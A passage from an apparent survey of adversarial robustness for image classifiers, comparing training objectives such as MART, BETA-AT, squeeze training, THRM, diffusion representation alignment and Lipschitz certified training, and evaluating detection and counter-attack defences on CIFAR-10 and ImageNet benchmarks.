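Their remedy rests on a bound. Let ℒ₁ and ℒ₂ be the average losses under two attacks, with ℒ₁ the larger. For each attack, take the furthest that it can move an image's logits, measured as a Euclidean distance, and average this over a sample of n images. Call the two averages Δ₁ and Δ₂. With high probability,

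$$\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 \le M\,(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2) + D$$

M limits how quickly the loss can change with the logits, and D shrinks as n grows. If neither attack can move the logits far, the network can't perform much worse under one attack than under the other. The method therefore adds a penalty on the largest distance that the known attack can move the logits. This penalty resembles the one in TRADES, but uses the Euclidean distance between logits instead of the KL divergence between probabilities.

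The bound gives limited assurance about unknown attacks, because one of its two distances depends on the new attack, so the developer can't measure it in advance. A small gap also doesn't mean that the network is robust, since a network that gives every image the same logits has no gap. The theorem also needs a loss that is bounded and changes smoothly with the logits. Cross-entropy is unbounded and the error count changes in jumps, so neither meets both conditions.

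The experiments by Dai and colleagues are stronger evidence. They used 12 types of attack in more than 100 combinations. In a sequence that included ℓ2 noise, StAdv and recolouring, the penalty raised union accuracy by 5.48% over the same procedure without it. Random noise, which takes little compute, could replace the penalty during initial training but not during fine-tuning, where the penalty improved union accuracy by up to 7.85%.

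The penalty in initial training also improved accuracy under StAdv before the network had seen that attack, which is real generalisation. The updates, by design, add new attacks to those used in training. Updating suits a developer who can detect new attacks and replace a deployed model quickly, but it doesn't protect anyone from the first use of an attack.

### Concentrated and spread-out ℓ1 attacks

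Calling an attack "unseen" can overstate how different it is, because the changes it allows may overlap with those allowed in training. For example, an ℓ1 budget limits the total change to an image but not how that change is spread across its colour values. If those values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 4 could change four of them completely or about 128 of them by 8/255 each. The second perturbation is also within the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so a network fully robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of that size would resist it.

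Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured how much ℓ1 attacks depend on large changes to a few values. They ran three ℓ1 attacks, including SLIDE, keeping the ℓ1 budget fixed and capping the change to any single value. After each step, they projected the perturbation back into the set that satisfies both limits.

On ordinary networks, the attacks rarely needed large changes. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, a cap of 32/255 or less on the change to any value preserved at least 95% of the original success rate, with a median of 97%. The largest change typically fell by 80%. For example, one attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 succeeded on 96.04% of images without a cap and 92.65% with a cap of 16/255. In six of the twelve CIFAR settings, a cap of 8/255 or less was enough, so those attacks worked almost as well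 within the standard ℓ∞ box.

The attack has to apply the cap during its search. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished perturbations instead, the success rate was up to 88 percentage points lower, because the attack could not spread the change over other values. A few capped attacks did better than the uncapped ones. A smaller set of allowed changes can't contain more adversarial examples, so the uncapped searches must have missed some. The number of queries also mattered in Scionis and colleagues' ℓ1 tests, where their ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of 13 models with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000.

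Adversarially trained networks, which matter most for cross-norm tests, gave more varied results, and no single cap suited all of them. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network lost 55 points under ℓ1 noise, but their test doesn't show how many of the successful perturbations were concentrated. Rerunning the attack with the cap set to the network's training budget of 4/255 would separate two causes of failure. Any success under that cap would be an ordinary within-budget failure of ℓ∞ training, and only the remaining successes would show a gap between the norms.

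## Training experiments with objectives aimed at the surviving examples

A developer can keep the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and change the loss or the attack's objective during training, instead of adding new kinds of perturbation. Most papers that propose such an objective report a gain over PGD adversarial training or TRADES, but small differences in training can produce gains of the same size. For example, early stopping seems to account for most of the nine-point gap between the PGD and TRADES networks on RobustBench. A comparison is therefore informative only if the methods share an architecture, a dataset and a stopping rule.

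Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) compared four training methods in *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a ResNet-18 seven times with each method and kept the checkpoint from each run that did best under 20-step PGD. The table gives average accuracies in per cent at 8/255. The first four columns of figures are for CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | SVHN, AutoAttack |
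|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.78 | 51.30 | 49.72 | 47.63 | 24.60 | 45.96 |
| TRADES | 82.41 | 52.76 | 50.43 | 49.37 | 24.71 | 49.51 |
| MART | 80.70 | 54.02 | 49.35 | 47.49 | 25.13 | 44.98 |
| Squeeze training | 83.10 | 54.62 | 51.43 | 50.50 | 25.61 | 50.54 |

### MART

PGD adversarial training treats an image the same way whether or not the model classified it correctly before the attack. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, argued that the misclassified images matter more for robustness and should get more weight. Their method, MART, finds an attacked image x′ with ordinary PGD on cross-entropy and then minimises

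$$-\ln p_y(x') - \ln\left(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\right) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\right)\left(1-p_y(x)\right)$$

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k, and y is the correct class. The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the attacked image. The second grows when a single wrong class has a high probability. The third is a TRADES-style penalty multiplied by the model's doubt about the unaltered image. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on that image, the multiplier is 0.1, and if it gives 0.2, the multiplier is 0.8.

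The second term partly addresses the weakness of cross-entropy that Robey and colleagues identified. Suppose the probabilities on one attacked image are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and on another (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), with the first class correct in both. Cross-entropy is 0.92 for both, although only the second is a mistake. The first two terms of MART add up to 1.27 for the first image and 1.61 for the second, so training penalises the mistake more. But the attack that picks x′ still maximises cross-entropy, so it can miss mistakes.

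MART's advantage depends on the attack used to test it. On CIFAR-10 it beat TRADES by 1.3 points under PGD but trailed by 1.9 under AutoAttack, where it did no better than PGD adversarial training. Most of its gain therefore seems to be resistance to attacks that maximise cross-entropy. MART also had the lowest clean accuracy in this comparison. Li and colleagues also found TRADES ahead under AutoAttack on a larger network, a WideResNet-34-10, with 52.94% to MART's 51.10%.

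This is less favourable to MART than the tests by Liu and colleagues, where MART beat PGD adversarial training by almost 4 points under AutoAttack. Their PGD baseline scored only 41.30%, compared with 47.63% here, so much of that lead may have come from a weak baseline. RobustBench lists a MART network at 56.29%, but that network was trained with extra images, so its score can't be compared with the 53.08% for TRADES.

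### BETA-AT

Robey and colleagues changed the attack instead of the loss. In BETA-AT, the developer still minimises cross-entropy on attacked images, but finds those images with the margin attack that they proposed:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{CE}\left(p_\theta(x+\delta^*),y\right)\right], \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\max_{j\ne y}\left(z_j(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\right)$$

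where z_j is the logit for class j. The developer updates the model on the perturbed image with the largest margin, using its original label. Because the attack searches separately for each wrong class, ten steps with ten classes take about 90 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for PGD. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it would take almost 10,000.

The table compares the checkpoint chosen by early stopping ("best") with the one at the end of training ("last"), for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The number after BETA-AT is the number of attack steps used in training; the other methods used ten. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size.

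| Training | Clean, best | PGD, best | PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.71 | 46.74 | 39.90 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| TRADES | 81.64 | 47.85 | 42.31 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
| MART | 78.80 | 49.08 | 41.12 | 45.00 | 42.90 |
| BETA-AT, 5 | 87.02 | 44.02 | 43.22 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA-AT, 10 | 85.37 | 45.67 | 45.39 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA-AT, 20 | 82.11 | 49.96 | 48.67 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

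BETA-AT with ten steps lost 0.3 points of accuracy under PGD between the best checkpoint and the last, while PGD adversarial training lost 6.8. With early stopping, the two methods had nearly the same accuracy under APGD, but BETA-AT was 1.7 points more accurate on clean images. BETA-AT with 20 steps did slightly better, but it used twice as many steps for each wrong class as PGD used in total.

It is uncertain how large a problem BETA-AT solves, because PGD adversarial training lost only 1.7 points when tested with APGD. APGD is normally the stronger attack, yet on the last PGD-trained checkpoint it found fewer mistakes than ten steps of plain PGD. Robey and colleagues don't explain this. They also didn't test these networks with a gradient-free attack, which would help rule out gradient masking.

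Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of giving the attacker the wrong objective. The experiment fits that explanation, but BETA-AT also uses nine times as much computation on each attack and chooses from more varied perturbations, which could itself make the training images harder to memorise. Running PGD from nine random starting points on every image would be a fairer control. Other remedies, including less confident labels and a penalty on the most vulnerable images, reduced robust overfitting without changing the attacker's objective.

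### Squeeze training

TRADES penalises the largest difference between the model's output on an image and its output anywhere else in the box. Squeeze training penalises the largest difference between any two points in the box, one with a higher loss than the original image and one with a lower loss. Li and colleagues call the low-loss points collaborative examples. They resemble hypocritical examples, but exist around correctly classified images as well as misclassified ones. The loss is

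$$\mathrm{CE}\left(p(x),y\right)+\beta\max_{x',\,x''}\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x')\,\|\,p(x'')\right)+\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x'')\,\|\,p(x')\right)\right]$$

where x′ must give the correct class at least as much probability as the original image does, and x″ at most as much.

For the linear classifier introduced at the start, a budget of 0.1 lets the score of 0.7 fall to 0.4 or rise to 1.0, so the probability of the correct class ranges from 0.599 to 0.731. TRADES compares the probability at the original input, 0.668, with the lowest value, 0.599, which gives a divergence of 0.010. Squeeze training compares the highest and lowest values, and the resulting divergence of 0.040 is four times as large.

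Each training step works as follows.

1. Make two copies of the image and add a tiny amount of random noise to each.
2. Compare the losses of the original and the two copies. Take the one with the highest loss as the adversarial example and the one with the lowest as the collaborative example.
3. Move both in the directions that increase the divergence between their outputs, and return them to the box.
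4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Update the model using cross-entropy on the original image plus the penalty on the final pair.

Li and colleagues first trained a network with a penalty on collaborative examples alone, before combining them with adversarial examples. Its accuracy under PGD rose well above the 0% of an ordinary network, though it had never trained on an adversarial example. It remained far less robust than a TRADES network and overfitted more. They also found that fewer than half of the points selected by the TRADES penalty were low-loss points, and that this share fell as training went on.

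On CIFAR-10, squeeze training beat TRADES by 1.1 points under AutoAttack and 0.7 on clean images. The AutoAttack gains on CIFAR-100 and SVHN were 0.9 and 1.0 points. These differences are small but well outside the confidence intervals, which on CIFAR-10 are about ±0.1 points for both methods. Li and colleagues also varied the penalty weight for both methods and tried three measures of divergence, and squeeze training gave a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy each time.

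Squeeze training keeps part of its gain over TRADES when both are combined with other improvements. Adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the model's parameters during training, raised robust accuracy to 50.31% for TRADES and 51.23% for squeeze training. On a WideResNet-34-10, the gain over TRADES was only 0.6 points. Li and colleagues also combined squeeze training with robust self-training, which also trains on 500,000 extra images labelled by an existing model. This raised robust accuracy from 59.54% to 60.75% on a WideResNet-28-10.

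### Hypocritical examples and THRM

Tao and colleagues tested how much hypocritical perturbations could raise the measured accuracy of a model that had learned nothing useful. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. It classified 9.8% of clean test images correctly, about the same as guessing, but 100% of hypocritically perturbed ones. Results were similar on other datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the perturbations raised the accuracy of a model trained on random labels from 0.48% to 99.99%.

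A simple fully connected network with random parameters and no training went from 8.56% to 99.56% accuracy on the perturbed test images, although an untrained WideResNet reached only 40.64%. The attacker knows the correct label of every test image and can push an undefended network towards almost any class, so a perfect score on such data reflects the attacker's knowledge of the labels.

Adversarial training makes it harder to change a network's prediction to an arbitrary class. On misclassified images, attacks towards one chosen wrong class succeeded much less often than attacks towards the true class, especially on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. This suggests that the network often computes some evidence for the true class even when it predicts another, so a small perturbation is enough to correct the prediction.

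To protect against hidden mistakes directly, Tao and colleagues proposed THRM, which stands for "trade-off for hypocritical risk minimization". Its loss has the same form as TRADES:

$$\mathrm{CE}\left(p(x),y\right)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x_{hyp})\right), \qquad x_{hyp}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{CE}\left(p(x'),y\right)$$

In each training step, PGD runs for ten steps, lowering the loss instead of raising it, to find the point in the box with the lowest loss. The developer then updates the model to classify the original image correctly, with a penalty on the difference between its outputs on the original and at the low-loss point. If the model misclassifies the original, this penalty discourages it from classifying a perturbed version correctly.

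Tao and colleagues trained networks with both methods at weights (λ) from 0 to 100. A heavier weight lowered both clean accuracy and the share of mistakes an attack could hide. For THRM on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 94.38% at λ = 0 to 73.65% at λ = 100, and the hideable share fell from 100% to 46%. The same weight has different effects in the two methods, so for a fairer comparison the table pairs networks with similar clean accuracy. Values are in per cent, and the last column is accuracy on hypocritically perturbed images minus clean accuracy.

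| Dataset | Training | Clean | Adversarial | Mistakes an attacker can hide | Hideable mistakes among all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, λ = 5 | 82.06 | 53.30 | 77 | 13.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | THRM, λ = 40 | 81.19 | 40.80 | 69 | 13.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, λ = 20 | 75.74 | 52.84 | 60 | 14.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | THRM, λ = 80 | 76.53 | 42.91 | 52 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES, λ = 1 | 64.05 | 24.72 | 80 | 28.8 |
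| CIFAR-100 | THRM, λ = 80 | 64.03 | 25.84 | 33 | 11.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | TRADES, λ = 5 | 49.14 | 21.80 | 53 | 27.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | THRM, λ = 80 | 49.42 | 21.62 | 25 | 12.9 |

On CIFAR-10, THRM is a poor choice for most purposes. It cuts the share of hideable mistakes by about 8 points, but its accuracy on ordinary adversarial examples is 10 to 12 points lower. Its best adversarial accuracy at any weight was 43.56% (λ = 100), while TRADES reached 53.44% (λ = 10).

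THRM gives up much less on datasets with more classes. At similar clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, it cut the number of hideable mistakes by more than half and was about as robust to ordinary adversarial examples. TRADES can still be more robust on these datasets if the developer accepts lower clean accuracy. Its best adversarial accuracy was 30.01% on CIFAR-100 and 23.76% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 26.67% and 21.71% for THRM.

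These figures come from PGD. The Carlini-Wagner attack again hid more mistakes. For the CIFAR-10 network trained with THRM at λ = 40, it hid 74% of them, compared with 69% for PGD. Gradient masking could also distort the comparison, since Li, Liang and colleagues found masking in all of their CIFAR-100 runs of TRADES at λ = 1.

THRM also gives less protection against poisoned training data. Tao and colleagues perturbed the CIFAR-10 training images so that an ordinary network trained on them scored only 11.13% on clean test images. TRADES raised this to 87.00% at λ = 1. THRM had almost no effect up to λ = 5 and reached 84.46% only at λ = 20.

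### Representations from diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then generate new ones. Developers of robust classifiers mostly use such models to produce extra training images. Huang, Chen and Lin (February 2026) also used a diffusion model's internal values, or representations, to guide the classifier in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*.

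Their reason was that these representations are already somewhat robust. When they trained a simple linear classifier on them, it resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network did, though it was still far less robust than an adversarially trained one. Their method, diffusion representation alignment, adds one term to the training loss:

$$L_{AT} - \lambda\cos\left(g\left(h(x')\right),\,d(x_t)\right)$$

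L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, here TRADES, and x′ is the attacked image. h(x′) is the classifier's representation of that image, and g is a small extra network that converts it into the diffusion model's format. d(x_t) is the diffusion model's representation of the unattacked image with a little random noise added. The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction.

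In each training step, the developer attacks the training image with ten-step PGD, computes both representations, and updates the classifier and the extra network but not the diffusion model. After training, the developer discards the diffusion model and the extra network, so the finished classifier is no slower than before.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent with and without alignment. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer. The networks in each row share an architecture and a set of images.

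| Network | Synthetic images | Clean, without | Clean, with | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62 | 89.18 | 55.27 | 57.71 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12 | 92.32 | 63.35 | 64.09 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 | 93.17 | 67.31 | 67.86 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 92.21 | 93.26 | 66.41 | 67.68 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35 | 95.13 | 71.31 | 72.03 |

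Alignment improved both clean and robust accuracy every time, which is unusual for a method that aims at robustness. It also raised accuracy by between 1.5 and 3.8 points under ℓ2 noise of 0.5, a perturbation that the networks hadn't trained on. On ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and with 4 million synthetic images, robust accuracy rose from 54.34% to 56.42% for a convolutional network and from 54.88% to 55.53% for a transformer.

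The gain is smaller with synthetic images than without them, so alignment and synthetic images seem to supply some of the same information. With 1 million images, training for twice as long without alignment gave 63.96% robust accuracy, nearly the same as the 64.09% with it. Clean accuracy was still higher with alignment, at 92.32% compared with 91.43%.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether any network trained on noisy images would work as a guide. They trained the same part of the diffusion model's architecture to classify noisy images rather than denoise them. Using it as the guide lowered robust accuracy to 62.62%, from 63.35% without a guide. The benefit therefore seems to depend on what a diffusion model learns from denoising.

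They then measured how many independent directions in its representation the classifier needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Without synthetic images, alignment raised the number from 14 to 42. Synthetic images alone lowered it to 11, so the two methods affect the network differently even though their gains overlap. Both methods also made the representations of ImageNet networks easier for sparse autoencoders to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis had found the same effect for adversarial training in general and interpreted it as a sign of less superposition.

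### Training for certificates

All of these methods leave open whether a stronger attack would find more adversarial examples. A developer can avoid that question by limiting how quickly the network's scores can change. A network is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d never moves its list of scores by more than L times d. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this turns the margin on an image into a guaranteed radius. For ℓ2 distances, the radius is

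$$r(x)=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

where F_y is the highest score and F_j the score of another class. An attacker closes the gap most efficiently by lowering the top score and raising the runner-up by half the gap each. The list of scores then moves by the gap divided by √2, which requires the input to move at least r(x).

Suppose L = 1 and the scores are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The margin is 0.5, so the radius is 0.5/√2, which is about 0.354, or 90/255 on the pixel scale. No ℓ2 perturbation smaller than this can change the prediction. The prediction may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a radius of at least a stated size.

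An ordinary network's Lipschitz constant is hard to calculate and usually large. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, but it is often far too high to be useful. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, yet a perturbation of about 0.07 reaches the decision boundary. For the same image, a Lipschitz-bounded network guarantees that its prediction stays the same within a radius of about 0.24.

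Developers therefore limit each layer's Lipschitz constant to at most 1, so that the whole network's constant is also at most 1. They mainly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A developer can add a penalty that pushes the weights towards orthogonality, compute orthogonal weights from unrestricted parameters, or use updates that keep the weights orthogonal after every step.

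The network also has to learn large margins, since a tiny margin gives a valid but useless certificate. One common loss subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score before computing cross-entropy:

$$t\cdot\mathrm{CE}\left(\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{F(x)-m\,e_y}{t}\right),\,y\right)$$

Here e_y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the temperature t controls how strongly training keeps pushing for larger margins. The offset is usually √2 times L times the target radius, or about 0.60 in the example above with a target radius of 108/255. Subtracting it lowers the correct class's score from 0.9 to 0.30, below the runner-up's 0.4, so training continues to push the two apart. Unlike PGD adversarial training, this needs no attack during training.

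Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained the largest networks of this kind so far. Their loss variant adapts the offset to the closest wrong class. After each gradient step, they update the weight matrices with a small rotation. This keeps the matrices orthogonal apart from rounding and approximation errors, which they correct once per epoch. The table gives their results in per cent for three ℓ2 radii.

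| Dataset | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | No | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
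| ImageNet | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

A separate network trained for a radius of 1 on ImageNet had a certified accuracy of 22.4% and a clean accuracy of 41.0%.

The certified 81.7% on CIFAR-10 is not directly comparable with the 73.71% of the leading network on RobustBench, because the two figures cover different sets of perturbations. The RobustBench figure uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows all 3,072 colour values to change by 8/255 at once. That gives an ℓ2 distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is 12 times the certified radius of 36/255. However, the ℓ2 radius allows a single colour value to change by 36/255, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

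Converted to ℓ∞, a certified radius of 36/255 guarantees that the prediction will not change under any perturbation of up to about 0.65/255, and a radius of 108/255 covers perturbations of up to about 1.9/255. Both ℓ∞ bounds are well below 8/255.

A comparison within ℓ2 is fairer. The transformer that Huang and colleagues trained with 50 million synthetic images and alignment had 73.68% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, even though its training used only ℓ∞ perturbations. The best certified accuracy was 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255, or about 0.42. Accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower bound, so some of the 18-point gap may come from adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed or certificates that understate robustness.

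Soundness also depends on the software. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of GloRo, an earlier certification method, that found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. A common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives too small a constant and therefore too large a radius. LipNeXt avoids that estimate, but its training uses low-precision arithmetic, so the validity of its certificates depends on how close to orthogonal its weights remain after rounding.

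### Objective, data and model size

Papers often combine a new objective with a larger network or more training images, so their headline figures don't isolate the effect of the objective. The comparisons below change one main factor at a time. All use CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and report robust accuracy in per cent and gains in percentage points. The figures come from Li and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and RobustBench.

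| What changed | Network and images | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD to MART | ResNet-18, no extra images | 47.63 | 47.49 | −0.1 |
| PGD to TRADES | ResNet-18, no extra images | 47.63 | 49.37 | 1.7 |
| TRADES to squeeze training | ResNet-18, no extra images | 49.37 | 50.50 | 1.1 |
| Squeeze training added to robust self-training | WideResNet-28-10, 500,000 extra images | 59.54 | 60.75 | 1.2 |
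| Diffusion alignment | WideResNet-34-10, no extra images | 55.27 | 57.71 | 2.4 |
| Diffusion alignment | WideResNet-28-10, 20 million synthetic images | 67.31 | 67.86 | 0.6 |
| 1 million to 20 million synthetic images | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.96 | 67.31 | 3.4 |
| ResNet-18 type to WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic images | 58.50 | 66.10 | 7.6 |

Changing the objective added at most 2.4 points, less than using more images or a much larger network. The row for synthetic images somewhat overstates the effect of data, because the network with 20 million images also trained for three times as many epochs. Diffusion alignment is hard to place in either category because it adds no images to the classifier's training set but uses a second network already trained on CIFAR-10.

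The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 100 million images from older generators at 63.38%. The same architecture reached 67.31% with 20 million images from a better diffusion model. The training procedures differed in other ways, but the result agrees with the scaling laws.

Size helps much less when data is scarce. Without extra images, a WideResNet-70-16 scores 57.14% on RobustBench, only 0.3 points above a WideResNet-34-20 from the same paper. Hu and colleagues found the same in certified training. Without synthetic images, enlarging their CIFAR-10 network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding synthetic images to the larger network's training data raised certified accuracy to 54.9%, and then doubling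 the network added 0.9 points.

Synthetic images also made it less important how a certified network keeps its Lipschitz constant low. Seven older designs trained with such images all had certified accuracies between 52.2% and 54.5% at 108/255. On ImageNet, synthetic images raised the certified accuracy of BRONet, a network with 86 million parameters, from 37.6% to 40.7% at 36/255. A LipNeXt network with a billion parameters reached 40.3% without synthetic images.

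## Tests of detection and rejection methods

A developer who can't make a network classify every attacked image correctly can have it reject suspicious images instead of classifying them. A detector selects the images to reject, usually by comparing a score for each image with a threshold.

### Detection metrics

A detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it rejects, and its false-positive rate is the share of unaltered images it rejects. A stricter threshold raises both. If one image in a thousand is an attack, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate produces more than 50 false alarms for each attack it catches.

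Neither rate shows how many of the system's answers an attacker can overturn. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a stricter measure, the robust error with rejection:

$$R_{rej}(f;\epsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbb{1}\left\{f(x)\ne y\ \text{ or }\ f(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\right\}\right]$$

Robust accuracy with rejection is the fraction of images on which the system succeeds. The system succeeds on an image only if it accepts and correctly classifies the unaltered version, and rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within the allowed perturbation size. A system that rejects everything therefore scores zero.

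Many papers report only separate rates for misclassified clean images, rejected clean images and missed attacks. Subtracting the sum of these rates from 100% gives a lower bound on robust accuracy with rejection. One CIFAR-10 detector misclassified 5% of clean images, rejected up to 20% of them and missed up to 19% of attacks. These rates total at most 44%, so robust accuracy with rejection would be at least 56% even if the failures all fell on different images. This bound holds only if the test used the strongest possible attacks.

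The measure also counts every rejected attack as a success for the defence, which doesn't suit every use. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, give the example of a self-driving car that detects and discards an altered stop sign but still fails to stop.

### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed a way to use the network's own confidence as the detector in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2020). Where PGD adversarial training asks for the original label throughout the box, their method asks for less and less confidence as the image moves away from the original. For a perturbation δ and K classes, the target probabilities are

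$$\lambda(\delta)\,e_y+\left(1-\lambda(\delta)\right)\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda(\delta)=\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

where e_y puts all the probability on the correct class and ρ controls how fast the target fades. With ten classes and ρ = 10, the target for the correct class is 1 on the original image, 0.41 at a tenth of the budget and 0.101 at half of it. The other nine classes then have almost 0.1 each, so the network should be close to maximally uncertain well before the edge of the box.

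The attack used in training searches for the altered image that makes the network most confident in some wrong class. The developer trains the network on a mixture of these images and unaltered ones. In use, the network rejects any image for which its highest class probability falls below a threshold. The developer sets this threshold after training, using separate clean images, so that the network accepts 99% of those it classifies correctly.

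A network that has learned to become less confident as perturbations grow may continue to do so beyond the range used in training, where ordinary adversarial training does not specify how the network should behave. Stutz and colleagues trained only with ℓ∞ perturbations. When allowed to reject low-confidence inputs, their networks withstood larger ℓ∞ perturbations and unseen ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 ones better than ordinary adversarially trained networks did, and were more accurate on clean images. The tests included attacks that raised the network's confidence in a wrong class, as an attacker must do to avoid rejection.

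Part of this improvement comes from counting rejections as successes. Training pushes the network towards near-total uncertainty at half the budget, so an attacker who only wants to stop it from answering can do so easily. The method suits a system that can pass rejected images to a person.

### Counter-attacks

Another family of methods attacks each incoming image again and observes the effect. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, using a TRADES network that correctly classified 8,492 clean CIFAR-10 test images. PGD changed the network's answer on 2,908 of them. The researchers then ran PGD again on these 2,908 altered images, pushing each one away from the class the network now gave. This changed the answer on 2,889 of them, and on 1,928 (66%) the answer returned to the correct class.

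If both attacks have the same budget, the second can reach the original image, which the network classifies correctly, so it isn't surprising that almost every wrong answer changed. A useful detector must also accept images that the network classifies correctly. The first attack failed on 5,584 images, and the second changed the answer on 2,551 of them. Rejecting every image whose class changed would catch 99% of the successful attacks but also reject 46% of the attacked images that the network still got right.

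Wu and colleagues don't reject anything. Their method, Hedge Defense, adds a perturbation of its own to every incoming image x′ and classifies the result. It uses 20 gradient steps to find a nearby image x″ that increases the total cross-entropy over all K classes:

$$\max_{\|x''-x'\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{c=1}^{K}-\ln p_c(x'')$$

This sum is smallest when all the classes are equally likely, so the steps move the image away from uncertain predictions. The sum doesn't depend on which class is correct. With three classes, the probabilities (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.15, 0.8, 0.05) both give 5.1. The method relies on a side effect of adversarial training, which makes the loss for the true class change more slowly than the losses for the others. The steeper losses contribute most to the gradient, so the wrong class usually loses probability first. Where the true class has the steeper loss,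 Hedge Defense turns correct answers into wrong ones.

The table gives the TRADES network's accuracy in per cent. The attacks target the network alone, and the defence changes the images afterwards.

| Attack | No defence | Random noise added | Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.92 | 84.69 | 83.99 |
| PGD | 55.83 | 56.03 | 58.99 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 54.47 | 58.65 | 69.98 |
| FAB | 53.56 | 69.33 | 74.31 |
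| Square Attack | 59.45 | 67.79 | 74.71 |
| AutoAttack | 53.09 | 54.51 | 61.28 |
| Strongest of nine attacks on each image | 53.06 | 53.02 | 56.21 |

The defence works best against attacks that stop as soon as they succeed. FAB's examples lie just beyond the decision boundary, so even random noise corrects many of them. PGD keeps increasing the loss after succeeding, and the defence gains only three points against it. Much of the examples' fragility therefore comes from where particular attacks stop, which an attacker can change.

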